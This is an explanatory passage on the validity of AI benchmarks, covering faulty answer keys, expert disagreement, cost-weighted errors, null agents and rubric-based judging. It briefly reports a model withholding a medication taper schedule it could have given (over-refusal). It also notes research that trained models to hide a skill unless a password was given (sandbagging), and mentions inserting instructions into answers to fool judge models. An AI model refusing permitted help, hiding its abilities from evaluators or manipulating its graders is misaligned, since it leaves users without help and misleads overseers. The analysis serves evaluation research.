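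Next, five new runs of the same model calculated each answer from the note alone, without seeing the original answer. The runs agreed sufficiently on 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model concluded that the question could not be answered from the note. These 286 conflicts make up 27.3% of the test set.

Finally, three physicians worked through 50 of the cases with the largest conflicts, one physician per case. They did most of the calculations without seeing either answer. Their results matched the recalculated answer in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%).

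Some of the original mistakes were severe. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook a hemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, a blood protein the note never mentioned. The formula subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, which gives 30 for this patient, then adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). The wrong value made the reference answer −2.75, which a model could match only by making the same mistake. In another case, a script double-counted one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Another question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

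The physicians saw only cases where the two keys conflicted, so the 20% figure does not apply to the original key as a whole. Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum because the 160 unresolved cases probably contain more mistakes. But the original key was right in 10 of the 50 cases, so some of the 286 conflicts are not mistakes in that key. If the same proportion held for all 286, about 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set, before counting any mistakes in the unresolved cases. The similar rates in the first two stages are weak confirmation because both stages used the same model. It seems fair to say that roughly a quarter of the original answers are wrong.

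### What a faulty key does to scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 10 of the reference answers are wrong. A perfect system scores 90%. A weaker system can beat it by repeating the key's mistakes:

| System | Right on the 90 sound questions | Right on the 10 with wrong keys | Repeats the key's mistake | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
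| A | 86 | 2 | 8 | 94% | 88% |
| B | 86 | 2 | 0 | 86% | 88% |

Systems A and B are equally accurate, but A scores eight points higher because its mistakes coincide with the key's. More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys, p the system's accuracy on questions with sound keys, and r the share of the key's mistakes that it repeats. Its score is

s = (1 − e)p + er

and it beats a perfect system when r is greater than (1 − e)(1 − p) / e. With 10% of the keys wrong, a system that gets 95% of the sound questions right has to repeat more than 45% of the mistakes. With 27% wrong, it has to repeat only about 14%. This can happen if the system trained on answers from the same source, or if it misreads a note in the same way as the model that wrote the key.

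Ye and colleagues graded four leading models on the 887 resolved cases from MedCalc-Bench. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher with the revised key. The two keys agree on only 601 of these cases, so a system that gave every answer in the revised key would have scored about 68% with the original. The best model scored slightly higher than that, so either it repeated some of the original mistakes or some of the revised answers are wrong. In both cases, the original key could not distinguish a strong model from a perfect one.

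The revised key may have its own bias. Most of its answers came from Gemini, a language model, using web search and a Python tool. The four models had the same kinds of tools, so part of their improvement could come from mistakes they share with Gemini.

A faulty key also does harm when developers train on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, both copies scored 28% before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers scored 51.9%.

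Those 50 cases exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers picked them for large conflicts between the two keys. On the 887 cases, the difference was 8.7 points, even though the grading used the recalculated key, which favors the second copy. On three other medical test sets, the difference was about one point.

### Vulnerabilities that don't work

In computer security, benchmark builders need to test their reference answers by running the attacks, which can often settle whether an answer is right. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. Its answer key lists 120 vulnerabilities from 40 earlier audits, most of them public contests. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed some of these vulnerabilities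 and concluded that at least four of those listed as high-severity cannot be exploited.

The contract blocks one of the four supposed flaws, in which a trader cancels the same order twice and collects two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects cancellations of orders without one. Another attack needs a subtraction to wrap around from below zero to a huge number, which that contract's version of the programming language prevents. An agent that correctly dismisses such a flaw would lose credit for supposedly missing it.

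OpenZeppelin does not say how many entries it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its finding. Four entries are 3.3% of the full list, and the company warns that there may be more. It also sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools, so confirmation from someone without a commercial interest would help. However, other researchers can test its claims because they are about how code behaves. OpenZeppelin recommends that every entry come with an exploit that others can reproduce. That would be a much cheaper safeguard than asking several physicians to repeat a diagnosis.

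### A correct key can still mark the wrong skill

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) examines both the key and the task, using a later version of the benchmark, MedCalc-Bench Verified. It reports more than 20 errors in the scripts that compute the answers. One script misspelled "liver disease", so no patient with liver disease got points for it. Another used a conversion factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches, which understated the opioid dose about 18-fold.

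These are answer-key errors, so they damage outcome validity. One item on the list is less clearly an error. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na, a formula for scoring liver disease, with its successor, MELD 3.0. The older formula may have been out of date, but a script that applied it properly did not miscalculate.

In the second part of the audit, the models received the formula along with the question. GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on all 1,100 test cases, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. The paper's abstract combines these results into a rise from about 52% to 81–85%, although only GLM-4.6V started near 52%.

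This improvement raises a question of task validity and is unrelated to wrong answers in the key. Physicians look up formulas, so a model that reads the note correctly but misremembers a coefficient fails without lacking a clinical skill. Khandekar and colleagues, however, counted knowing the formula among the abilities the benchmark tests, so the original task is valid by their definition. The problem arises when someone presents the score as a measure of clinical reasoning.

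Memory for formulas may not explain the whole rise in scores. The supplied formulas came from the benchmark's own code, so they also showed which version of a formula to use. The new prompt required a unit with each value, which may have reduced other errors. The starting scores are uncertain too, since GLM-4.6V may have used a Python tool for its arithmetic without being instructed to.

Krohn-Grimberghe then gave a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still failed when given the formula and additional guidance. It solved 140. The audit attributed 19 of the remaining 58 failures to the key or the grader and 29 to the model, and left 10 undecided. Those 19 cases are 1.7% of the test set, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the 27% that Ye and colleagues found, because Krohn-Grimberghe had already corrected the scripts, the later version had replaced many cases,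 and this stage covered only failures. If a model makes the same mistake as the key, its answer is marked correct, so a review of failures can't find that mistake.

Scores are also hard to compare because several versions are in use. Ye and colleagues estimate that one revision replaced about 70% of the original test cases, and their attempt to reproduce Anthropic's published results suggests that the company used the original version. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites both audits as reasons to use a corrected release and compare scores only within one fixed version, which is a sensible minimum.

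### When the answer depends on missing facts

Some MedCalc-Bench questions have more than one defensible answer. One note describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was 1.0 at a clinic visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The standard formula for kidney function gives 60.6 with the earlier value and 30.3 with the later one. Krohn-Grimberghe counts the emergency value as correct and added a rule to one version of the prompt telling models to use it. Without that rule, the prompt doesn't specify which value to use. The physicians in the study by Ye and colleagues noted the same problem in at least eight cases, where the question did not specify whether to calculate a score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge.

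The right formula can also depend on date and place. To compare opioids, physicians convert each dose to its morphine equivalent. Older guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, multiplied methadone doses above 60 milligrams a day by 12, while its current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 milligrams therefore converts to 960 under the old rule and 376 under the new one, a gap far too large for a 5% tolerance to cover. Ye and colleagues found that documents from Maryland and Utah still reflect the older rule.

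Other notes lack a value that the formula needs. The original key still has a number for these cases, so a model that correctly declines to answer fails, and one that invents the missing value may pass. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such cases and changing the reference answer to "unknown". The cases then test whether the system notices the missing value, as a clinician would want it to. Builders also need enough answerable cases to catch a system that declines too often.

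### When experts disagree

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had implicitly applied particular articles of law. They agreed on 66.6% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A third annotator decided the 339 disputed cases.

If the benchmark had used one annotator's judgments as its key, the other would have scored about 67%. The score alone can't show whether a system that matches it is as good as a trained lawyer or makes errors that no lawyer would make. The study's title states its conclusion that models fail where experts disagree, but "failing" on those cases partly means disagreeing with whichever side the third annotator took.

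Some legal questions are less contentious. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers marked models' answers to Greek bar exam questions. Their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Marking an exam answer is probably easier to agree on than deciding what a court left unsaid. Agreement can also vary within one benchmark. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts assessed each document for compliance with the EU's AI Act. On one credit-scoring system, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5, which average to 3.7, a score none of them gave. They differed much less on most other documents.

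Independent answers can also help separate disputes from mistakes. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, had pairs of participants answer the same questions. The key was suspect if both participants gave the same answer and it differed from the key, while the question might be ambiguous if their answers differed from each other. In a separate review of a sample of the questions, a lawyer found that 12.1% had wrong reference answers.

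Medical benchmarks often use expert review without measuring disagreement. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), for example, built 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist for advice. The agent being tested works in a simulated record system, where it looks up test results, orders drugs or tests and writes a plan. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks for clarity, sound reasoning, completeness, safety and consistency with the patient's record. An AI agent then revised each task, and physicians approved or rejected every change. Each review took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average.

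The reviewers were asked to check that each task faithfully represented the specialist's original answer, and they had a summary of the solution. Liu and colleagues don't report how often physicians agreed with each other. The review can therefore catch a wrong dose or an unsafe instruction, but it doesn't show how often a second specialist would have advised something else. Eight of the eleven reviewers worked only in internal or hospital medicine, while the tasks cover 21 specialties.

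GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, completed 46% of the tasks. When its clinical reasoning failed, it seldom reached a wrong conclusion; more often, it left out a required detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan. Many of these omissions may be real errors, but others may involve details that one specialist considered essential and another would have left out. If a second specialist answered even 30 of the cases without seeing the first answer, comparing the two would give some idea of how many omissions reflect this kind of disagreement.

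### What the remedies cost

Builders can ask another expert to decide each disputed case, as the French study did. This produces a single answer that any grader can use, but it takes a lot of time. If three physicians each spent 20 minutes on every MedCalc-Bench test case, they would need 1,047 hours. Ye and colleagues saved time by sending physicians only the cases where two automated answers conflicted, though this misses mistakes that both answers share. Unless builders also publish the original votes, readers can't tell whether three experts agreed unanimously or split two to one.

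Accepting several answers works well when each follows from a recognized rule. For the methadone question, the grader could accept both 960 and 376, but a system would then get credit for the old rule even where the new one applies. Stating the date and the guideline in the question is usually better, though the benchmark then no longer tests whether the system can choose the right guideline.

A third option is to record how many experts chose each answer. If two of three experts consider a product compliant, the grader can give partial credit to each answer, or compare the experts' split with the probabilities in the model's answer. Ye and colleagues discuss this approach but keep single answers. Its main drawback is that it needs many experts. After a two-to-one vote, the share of all experts who would side with the majority could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Thirty experts who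 split 20 to 10 would narrow the range to about 47–83%. The majority can also be wrong, for instance if most of the experts learned an outdated rule.

Removing disputed cases takes the least work and makes the remaining scores easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues report that an earlier cleanup of MedCalc-Bench recommended dropping 10.3% of cases after a clinician's review. Removal is reasonable for questions no one can answer, but removing every case on which experts disagree would leave only the easy ones. The French data would lose a third of its cases, including many for which a client would most want a lawyer's advice. Two systems could then score equally well even if one flags uncertain cases for a person to review and the other answers them all with confidence.

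A benchmark can avoid this loss by scoring disputed cases separately from those with an agreed answer and reporting a second expert's score on each group. This requires at least two independent expert answers per case, which neither MedCalc-Bench nor PhysicianBench has.

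## What if some errors cost more than others?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still rank systems in the wrong order, because a pass rate counts a needless examination the same as a missed heart attack. A benchmark flaw therefore matters more if it hides the more harmful kind of error.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers weigh false alarms against missed cases with a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit. Correct alarms are the income, false alarms are the expenditure, and an exchange rate converts one into the other:

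net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

For a system that flags urgent patients in a hospital, n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of urgent patients it flags, and FP (false positives) is the number of non-urgent patients it flags. The threshold t is the lowest probability of urgency at which a clinician would want a patient flagged. A clinician who would act on a 5% chance accepts up to 19 false alarms for each urgent patient found. Setting t = 0.05 therefore treats missing an urgent patient as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the exchange rate t/(1 − t) is 1/19.

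Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent:

| | Urgent patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 150 | 84.5% | 0.087 |
| System B | 70 | 50 | 92.0% | 0.067 |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |

System A's net benefit is 0.095 − 0.150/19 = 0.087, equivalent to finding 87 of the urgent patients with no false alarms. B is 7.5 points more accurate than A, and even a program that flags no one is more accurate than A.

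Accuracy also weights errors, treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it ranks systems in the same order as net benefit at t = 0.5. In this example, A is better than B whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, so a hospital can choose between them without fixing the ratio at exactly 19.

Accuracy can also mislead on real data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, using records of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumors and 164 benign ones, for an accuracy of 79%. Recommending advanced surgery for every woman would be only 49% accurate, but its net benefit would be 0.43, close to the model's 0.44. Correcting the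 model's probabilities, which had been too low, improved its estimates but lowered its accuracy at that threshold.

### Which flaws matter most

Suppose the answer key wrongly marks ten urgent patients as non-urgent, and system A flagged all ten. The grader then counts 85 true positives and 160 false positives for A. A's accuracy falls by one percentage point, but its net benefit falls by about 12%, from 0.087 to 0.077. If system B missed all ten, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, and A's lead in net benefit shrinks by more than half.

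If a grader instead misreads "not urgent" as an alarm for ten routine patients, A's accuracy again falls by one point, but its net benefit falls by only 0.6%. An audit that reported 1% of verdicts as wrong in both cases would hide a twentyfold difference in effect. Auto Benchmark Audit's severity scale doesn't capture this difference either, because it measures how badly a flaw damages a task, not how much harm the hidden error could do to a patient.

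Auditors should therefore check more of the cases where a mistake in the key would hide a serious error. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 patients will include one of the ten mislabeled patients on average, and none about a third of the time. If the auditor instead checks 100 of the 160 patients whom A flagged and the key marks as non-urgent, the sample should include about six of the ten.

Checking only A's disputed alarms can bias the comparison because it can only improve A's score, so the auditor should also check the disputed alarms of every other system. A smaller random sample of the remaining cases can catch mistakes that the systems share with the key. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each finding by the number of cases it represents. For example, if the auditor checks 50 of the other 840 patients, each mistake found there counts as about 17.

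### Null agents that flag everyone or always refer

τ-bench's do-nothing agent exposed a grader that rewarded inaction. When errors have unequal costs, builders should also run null agents that avoid the costliest error by default, such as one that flags every patient or always refers the user to a specialist. In the example above, flagging everyone earns 60% of A's net benefit without any medical knowledge.

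Comparisons of this kind are routine in medical decision analysis. Vickers and van Calster's papers both compare using a model with treating everyone and with treating no one. Sometimes one of these simple policies is the better choice. In the prostate cancer example that Vickers and colleagues use, patients who want a biopsy even at a 2% risk of aggressive cancer do better if doctors biopsy everyone with a raised blood marker, without using the model.

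*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a null agent, a hypothetical "Do Nothing" system, in a benchmark of language models. The benchmark consists of 100 cases in which a primary care physician asks a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. If the benchmark counted every case without potential severe harm as a pass, "Do Nothing" would therefore score 63% and the worst AI system about 75%. A score of 63% for doing nothing wouldn't prove that the benchmark was broken, because the cases mostly involve puzzling but not very urgent problems, and waiting may be safe for some of them.

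A system that always declines to answer can satisfy a badly written safety requirement. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract allows an automatic checker to flag at most 5% of the answers that its AI assistant releases. An assistant that releases no answers always meets this limit. Khosravi and Huo therefore also require their method to release answers whenever it can do so safely.

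A null agent's pass doesn't always reveal a flaw, because declining is sometimes the correct answer, so the auditor has to check which tasks the agent passed. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, gives an example in which a colleague asks whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going to the client. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as rand, so a holding of about $260,000 looks like $26 million. The correct advice is to withhold the reports, but an agent that always gives this advice will fail, because the rubric also requires it to identify and quantify the error and not to object to another price that is correct.

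*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes 54 medical scenarios in which too much caution could hurt the user and six in which caution is right. An agent that always refers the user elsewhere should pass the six and do badly on most of the others. But under the main judge model's rubric, a refusal with an actionable referral scores no worse than 1 on a 0–4 scale of harm from omission, so that agent could do well on both kinds of scenario.

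In a second evaluation with a different protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 551 responses as causing some harm by omission. The main judge rated 477 of them as causing none. Two physicians who applied the main judge's rubric to 100 responses agreed with the judge at least about as closely as they agreed with each other, so replacing the judge would probably not remove the difference. Gringras considers the rubric too lenient, but that argument depends on how harmful a referral is.

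One scenario shows why this is hard to settle. A patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to taper off it. Claude Opus refused to provide a schedule in all five graded responses, but warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it provided a schedule every time. This suggests the model withheld something it could have provided. But no guideline validates the ten-day schedule in the reference answer, so a cautious clinician could reasonably defend the refusal.

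### When a low score is the dangerous error

In a test of whether a model can break into networks or help build a weapon, a score that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high, because a developer who trusts the low score may release the model without the safeguards it needs. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, to avoid underestimating what they can do. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts or access to tools.

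METR (2024) similarly advises evaluators to test the best-performing version of a model and separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from "real" limits on its ability. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the result may still be too low if evaluators miss some fixable problems, or too high if they mistake a real limitation for a spurious failure.

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds on 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model would succeed on 25% if every task worked, but 30% of the tasks are broken and no one can pass them. If the broken tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, the model scores 17.5% and the company releases it without the safeguards. A BenchJack-style attack would not reveal this problem, because it looks for undeserved passes. To find the broken tasks, the company would need to run a known solution to each task,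 look for impossible requirements and read the logs of failed runs. In a test like this, outdated websites like those that lowered scores on OSWorld would be a safety problem.

A null agent's score also means something different here, because an agent that does nothing scores zero on the hacking tasks, and zero is the score one would hope to see from a harmless model. A capable model could also score zero if it refused to take part or if the evaluators gave it poor tools. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have discovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. It trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, to test how well evaluators can find such abilities.

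Limited computing budgets can also lower scores. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents more computing time, their success rates rose by up to 25 percent, with large gains in cybersecurity (The Decoder, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*). A benchmark with sound tasks and a sound grader could still make a dangerous model look safe if the test stopped too early.

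Inflated scores can do harm here too, such as by leading to needless restrictions on a useful model. But the same flaw can affect readers differently. The faults in CVE-Bench's original grader made agents look better at attacking websites than they were. That could mislead a company buying an agent to test its own defenses, while it would make a safety assessor too cautious. Auditors should report whether each flaw raises or lowers scores, because neither reader can decide what to do from a single count of flaws.

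### Benchmarks that weight harm

Net benefit suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to flag a patient. Medical advice can be wrong in many ways, so some benchmarks assign a weight to each error. For NOHARM, three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving out the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm. Ratings of 2 and 8 indicate moderate harm, and ratings of 3 and 7 indicate mild harm. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

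The physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. They agreed well about what to do, but less well about how much harm an error would cause. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though they correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues treat a harm as severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise lower it by one level. This prevents a single alarmed physician from dominating the score, but may hide some severe harms.

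The weights were chosen so that small changes to them would barely affect the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking more dependable, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The grader may also misjudge the errors that carry the most weight. Omissions account for more than 80% of NOHARM's severe errors, and Wu and colleagues say that the grader often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. Overall, the grader agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.80 compared with 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but that figure covers all kinds of actions. Measuring agreement on severe omissions alone would better check the errors that matter most.

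Other benchmarks penalize unsafe behavior more simply. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) gives an agent zero for clinical conduct if it commits one critical violation, such as a serious breach of the limits on what it may do. Good work elsewhere can't make up for the violation, which seems right for some actions. However, an agent with one violation gets the same conduct score as an agent with ten, and a single false detection can reduce an otherwise perfect conduct score to zero. Builders who use this rule should check every reported violation by hand.

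Unlike HealthBench, a test of health conversations, DAYJOB doesn't weight its criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so missing a minor detail counts the same as missing a disaster. Lowering the pass mark to 95% would allow for minor omissions, but an attempt could then also pass despite a decisive one. In the fund example, an agent could find the pricing error, wrongly advise sending the reports as soon as someone confirms the currency, and still pass because it missed only one of 20 criteria. Finley and colleagues point out this problem themselves. Requiring all the decisive criteria and allowing some leeway on the rest would avoid it, though someone would have to decide which criteria are decisive.

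### The dispute over weights

Critics can fairly object that weights are value judgments. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, says that the gains and losses behind net benefit are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Van Calster and colleagues add that these gains and losses can vary with the patient, the health system and the clinician. When ADNEX's developers consulted clinicians from several countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that NOHARM's harm ratings are subjective and come mostly from specialists at academic medical centers.

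However, a plain pass rate also makes a value judgment, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues say that treating missed cases and false alarms as equally important is almost never right in medicine. Readers can at least dispute an explicit weight. The stronger form of the objection is that a company could test its system first and then pick the weights that make it look best. Builders can prevent this by publishing a range of weights before they run the test.

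Reporting results over that range also shows whether the disagreement matters. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians who disagreed about the threshold could still agree that the model was useful. In the invented example, the disagreement would matter, because system A is better at 5% but system B is better at 40%, where A does worse than flagging no one.

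For open-ended answers, builders can report harmful advice and harmful omissions separately, as Gringras does, with counts at each level of severity. Gringras based IatroBench's weights only on clinical urgency, from 1 for most cases where caution is right to 4 for most emergencies, but also reports that three of the main findings hold without the weights. If builders publish the counts, a hospital with many specialists and a rural clinic with none can apply different weights to the same results.

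## What if success is judged by a rubric, a model or money?

NOHARM's harm ratings are a kind of rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a judge model uses to mark an open-ended answer. With a rubric, builders can test legal advice or a treatment plan without choosing a single reference answer. But a system can earn points on a rubric in many ways, some of which have little to do with good advice.

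### How a rubric score is computed

Many benchmarks use the formula from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Criteria with positive weights describe what a good answer contains, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller to use for a sore back:

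| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar drugs | +8 | met | |
| Suggests acetaminophen | +5 | met | met |
| Asks about other medicines and illnesses | +5 | | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | | met |
| Suggests heat or gentle exercise | +4 | | met |
| Explains when to see a doctor about the back | +3 | | met |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | | met |
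| Score | | 13/30 = 43% | 14/30 = 47% |

Answer B recommends "acetaminophen or ibuprofen". This advice is dangerous because ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes warfarin, yet B scores higher than A.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, uses this formula for overall scores. To compare models on particular kinds of criteria, it uses a version that runs from the lowest possible total to the highest. In the example, the lowest total is −8 and the highest is 30, so A scores 21/38 (55%) and B scores 22/38 (58%). A blank answer scores 8/38 (21%) because it avoids the fault. Builders who use this version should therefore publish the score of a null agent. Readers should check which formula produced a score before comparing it with another.

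### Why rubric scores can be too high

Answer B wins because its good points make up for one dangerous recommendation. The same can happen in PRBench, where experts reserve weights of −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical". An answer can recover those points by meeting a single important criterion. If the error really invalidates the answer, the score should be zero, as in MedHarnessBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead requires answers to meet several criteria together, so strengths can't offset gaps. An easier option for PRBench would be to report the share of answers with a critical error next to the average score, since the experts have already labeled those errors.

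Long answers have an advantage too. Each extra paragraph may meet another positive criterion, and it loses points only if a negative criterion covers what it adds. One of PRBench's negative criteria penalizes discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, but experts can't foresee every irrelevant or mistaken remark.

Length alone doesn't produce a top score. On PRBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among three models that wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best-scoring ones. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in finance with much shorter answers. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show whether one model would score higher by writing more. A better test is to have the same model write short and long versions of each answer with the same substance, then compare the scores.

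Some criteria reward an answer for mentioning a topic, even if it gets the topic wrong. An answer that gets the tax wrong will meet the criterion "Discusses the tax consequences of the sale" but not "States that the sale is exempt from capital gains tax". The judge's instructions can make this worse. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench judge prompt under which an answer doesn't have to include every example listed in a criterion that contains "such as" or "including". An answer that names only one warning sign may therefore meet a criterion that requires warning signs "such as black stools, vomiting blood or a sudden severe headache".

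Builders can test for all of this by grading a boilerplate answer, the rubric equivalent of a null agent. For a medical benchmark, the answer might advise every patient to consult a doctor, check for drug interactions and watch for severe symptoms. If it scores 30%, the first 30 points of any system's score are weak evidence of medical skill.

### How to check a judge model

Builders usually test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts, but the overall rate of agreement can hide the judge's main weakness, which is passing work that experts would fail. Suppose experts find that a set of answers meets 80 of 100 criteria. The judge marks 76 of those 80 as met, but also 12 of the 20 that the answers don't meet. Its false-pass rate is therefore 60%, even though it agrees with the experts on 84 of the 100 criteria.

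To expose this, evaluators can calculate an F1 score for each class of verdict:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the "met" class, TP is the number of criteria that both the judge and the experts consider met, FP is the number that only the judge considers met, and FN is the number that only the experts consider met. The judge's F1 is 0.90 for "met" and 0.50 for "not met". Their average, macro F1, is 0.70, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.41. Both are more informative than the 84%, but neither shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict, so builders should also publish the false-pass and false-fail rates.

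*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful comparison of this kind. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics marked answers to 159 questions without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. To measure how well a physician does the judge's job, the researchers then scored each one against the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements.

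Their standard for accepting the judge was less strict. The judge could pass by reaching the lower quartile of the physicians' macro F1 scores. With three physicians, it could do that and still score below two of them. It could also pass if its 95% interval included the physicians' average, which is easier with a smaller sample because the interval is wider. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on another model's answers.

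A judge should also give the same verdict when it marks the same answer twice. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges on HealthBench. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 27B agreed with a stronger reference model about equally often (84.5% and 85.5%), but their consistency across repeated markings was 70.9% and 91.6%. With the less consistent judge, a system's score can change between runs even when its answers stay the same.

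A consistent judge can still be wrong, however. A text search that ignores negation, for example, makes the same mistake every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study by Gurram in which a text-search grader's agreement with people was barely above chance (kappa 0.049), while agreement between two people was 0.835. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three models only 0.432, so adding judges doesn't guarantee better grading.

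Finally, evaluators should test the judge on answers written to exploit it. They can rewrite answers that experts have failed without correcting the substance, for instance by making them longer or more confident, adding phrases that sound like rubric criteria, or inserting instructions to the judge. The share of rewritten answers that the judge passes shows how easily a system could exploit it. Ordinary agreement studies can miss this weakness because they include few answers written for this purpose.

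### HealthBench and PRBench

According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. GPT-4.1 was the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that its macro F1 against physicians was 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

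These numbers suggest that GPT-4.1 grades about as well as a physician. But most of the cases in that average are easy, and no one has yet shown how well it grades the cases where physicians disagree, which are about 22.5% of the total. Differences in rubric design and in the physicians' specialties explained little of that disagreement, so clearer criteria alone may not remove it.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well AI models help clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations, written by physicians from 50 countries and 26 specialties, to 525 tasks. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the official score adjusts for answer length because length can influence an automated judge.

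*MDIA* reports a flaw in the reference code for running HealthBench Professional. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician sends a follow-up message, but the code gives the model only the last message. The rubric assumes the model has the whole conversation, so the judge may penalize the model for not using facts it never received. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the benchmark that ranks them.

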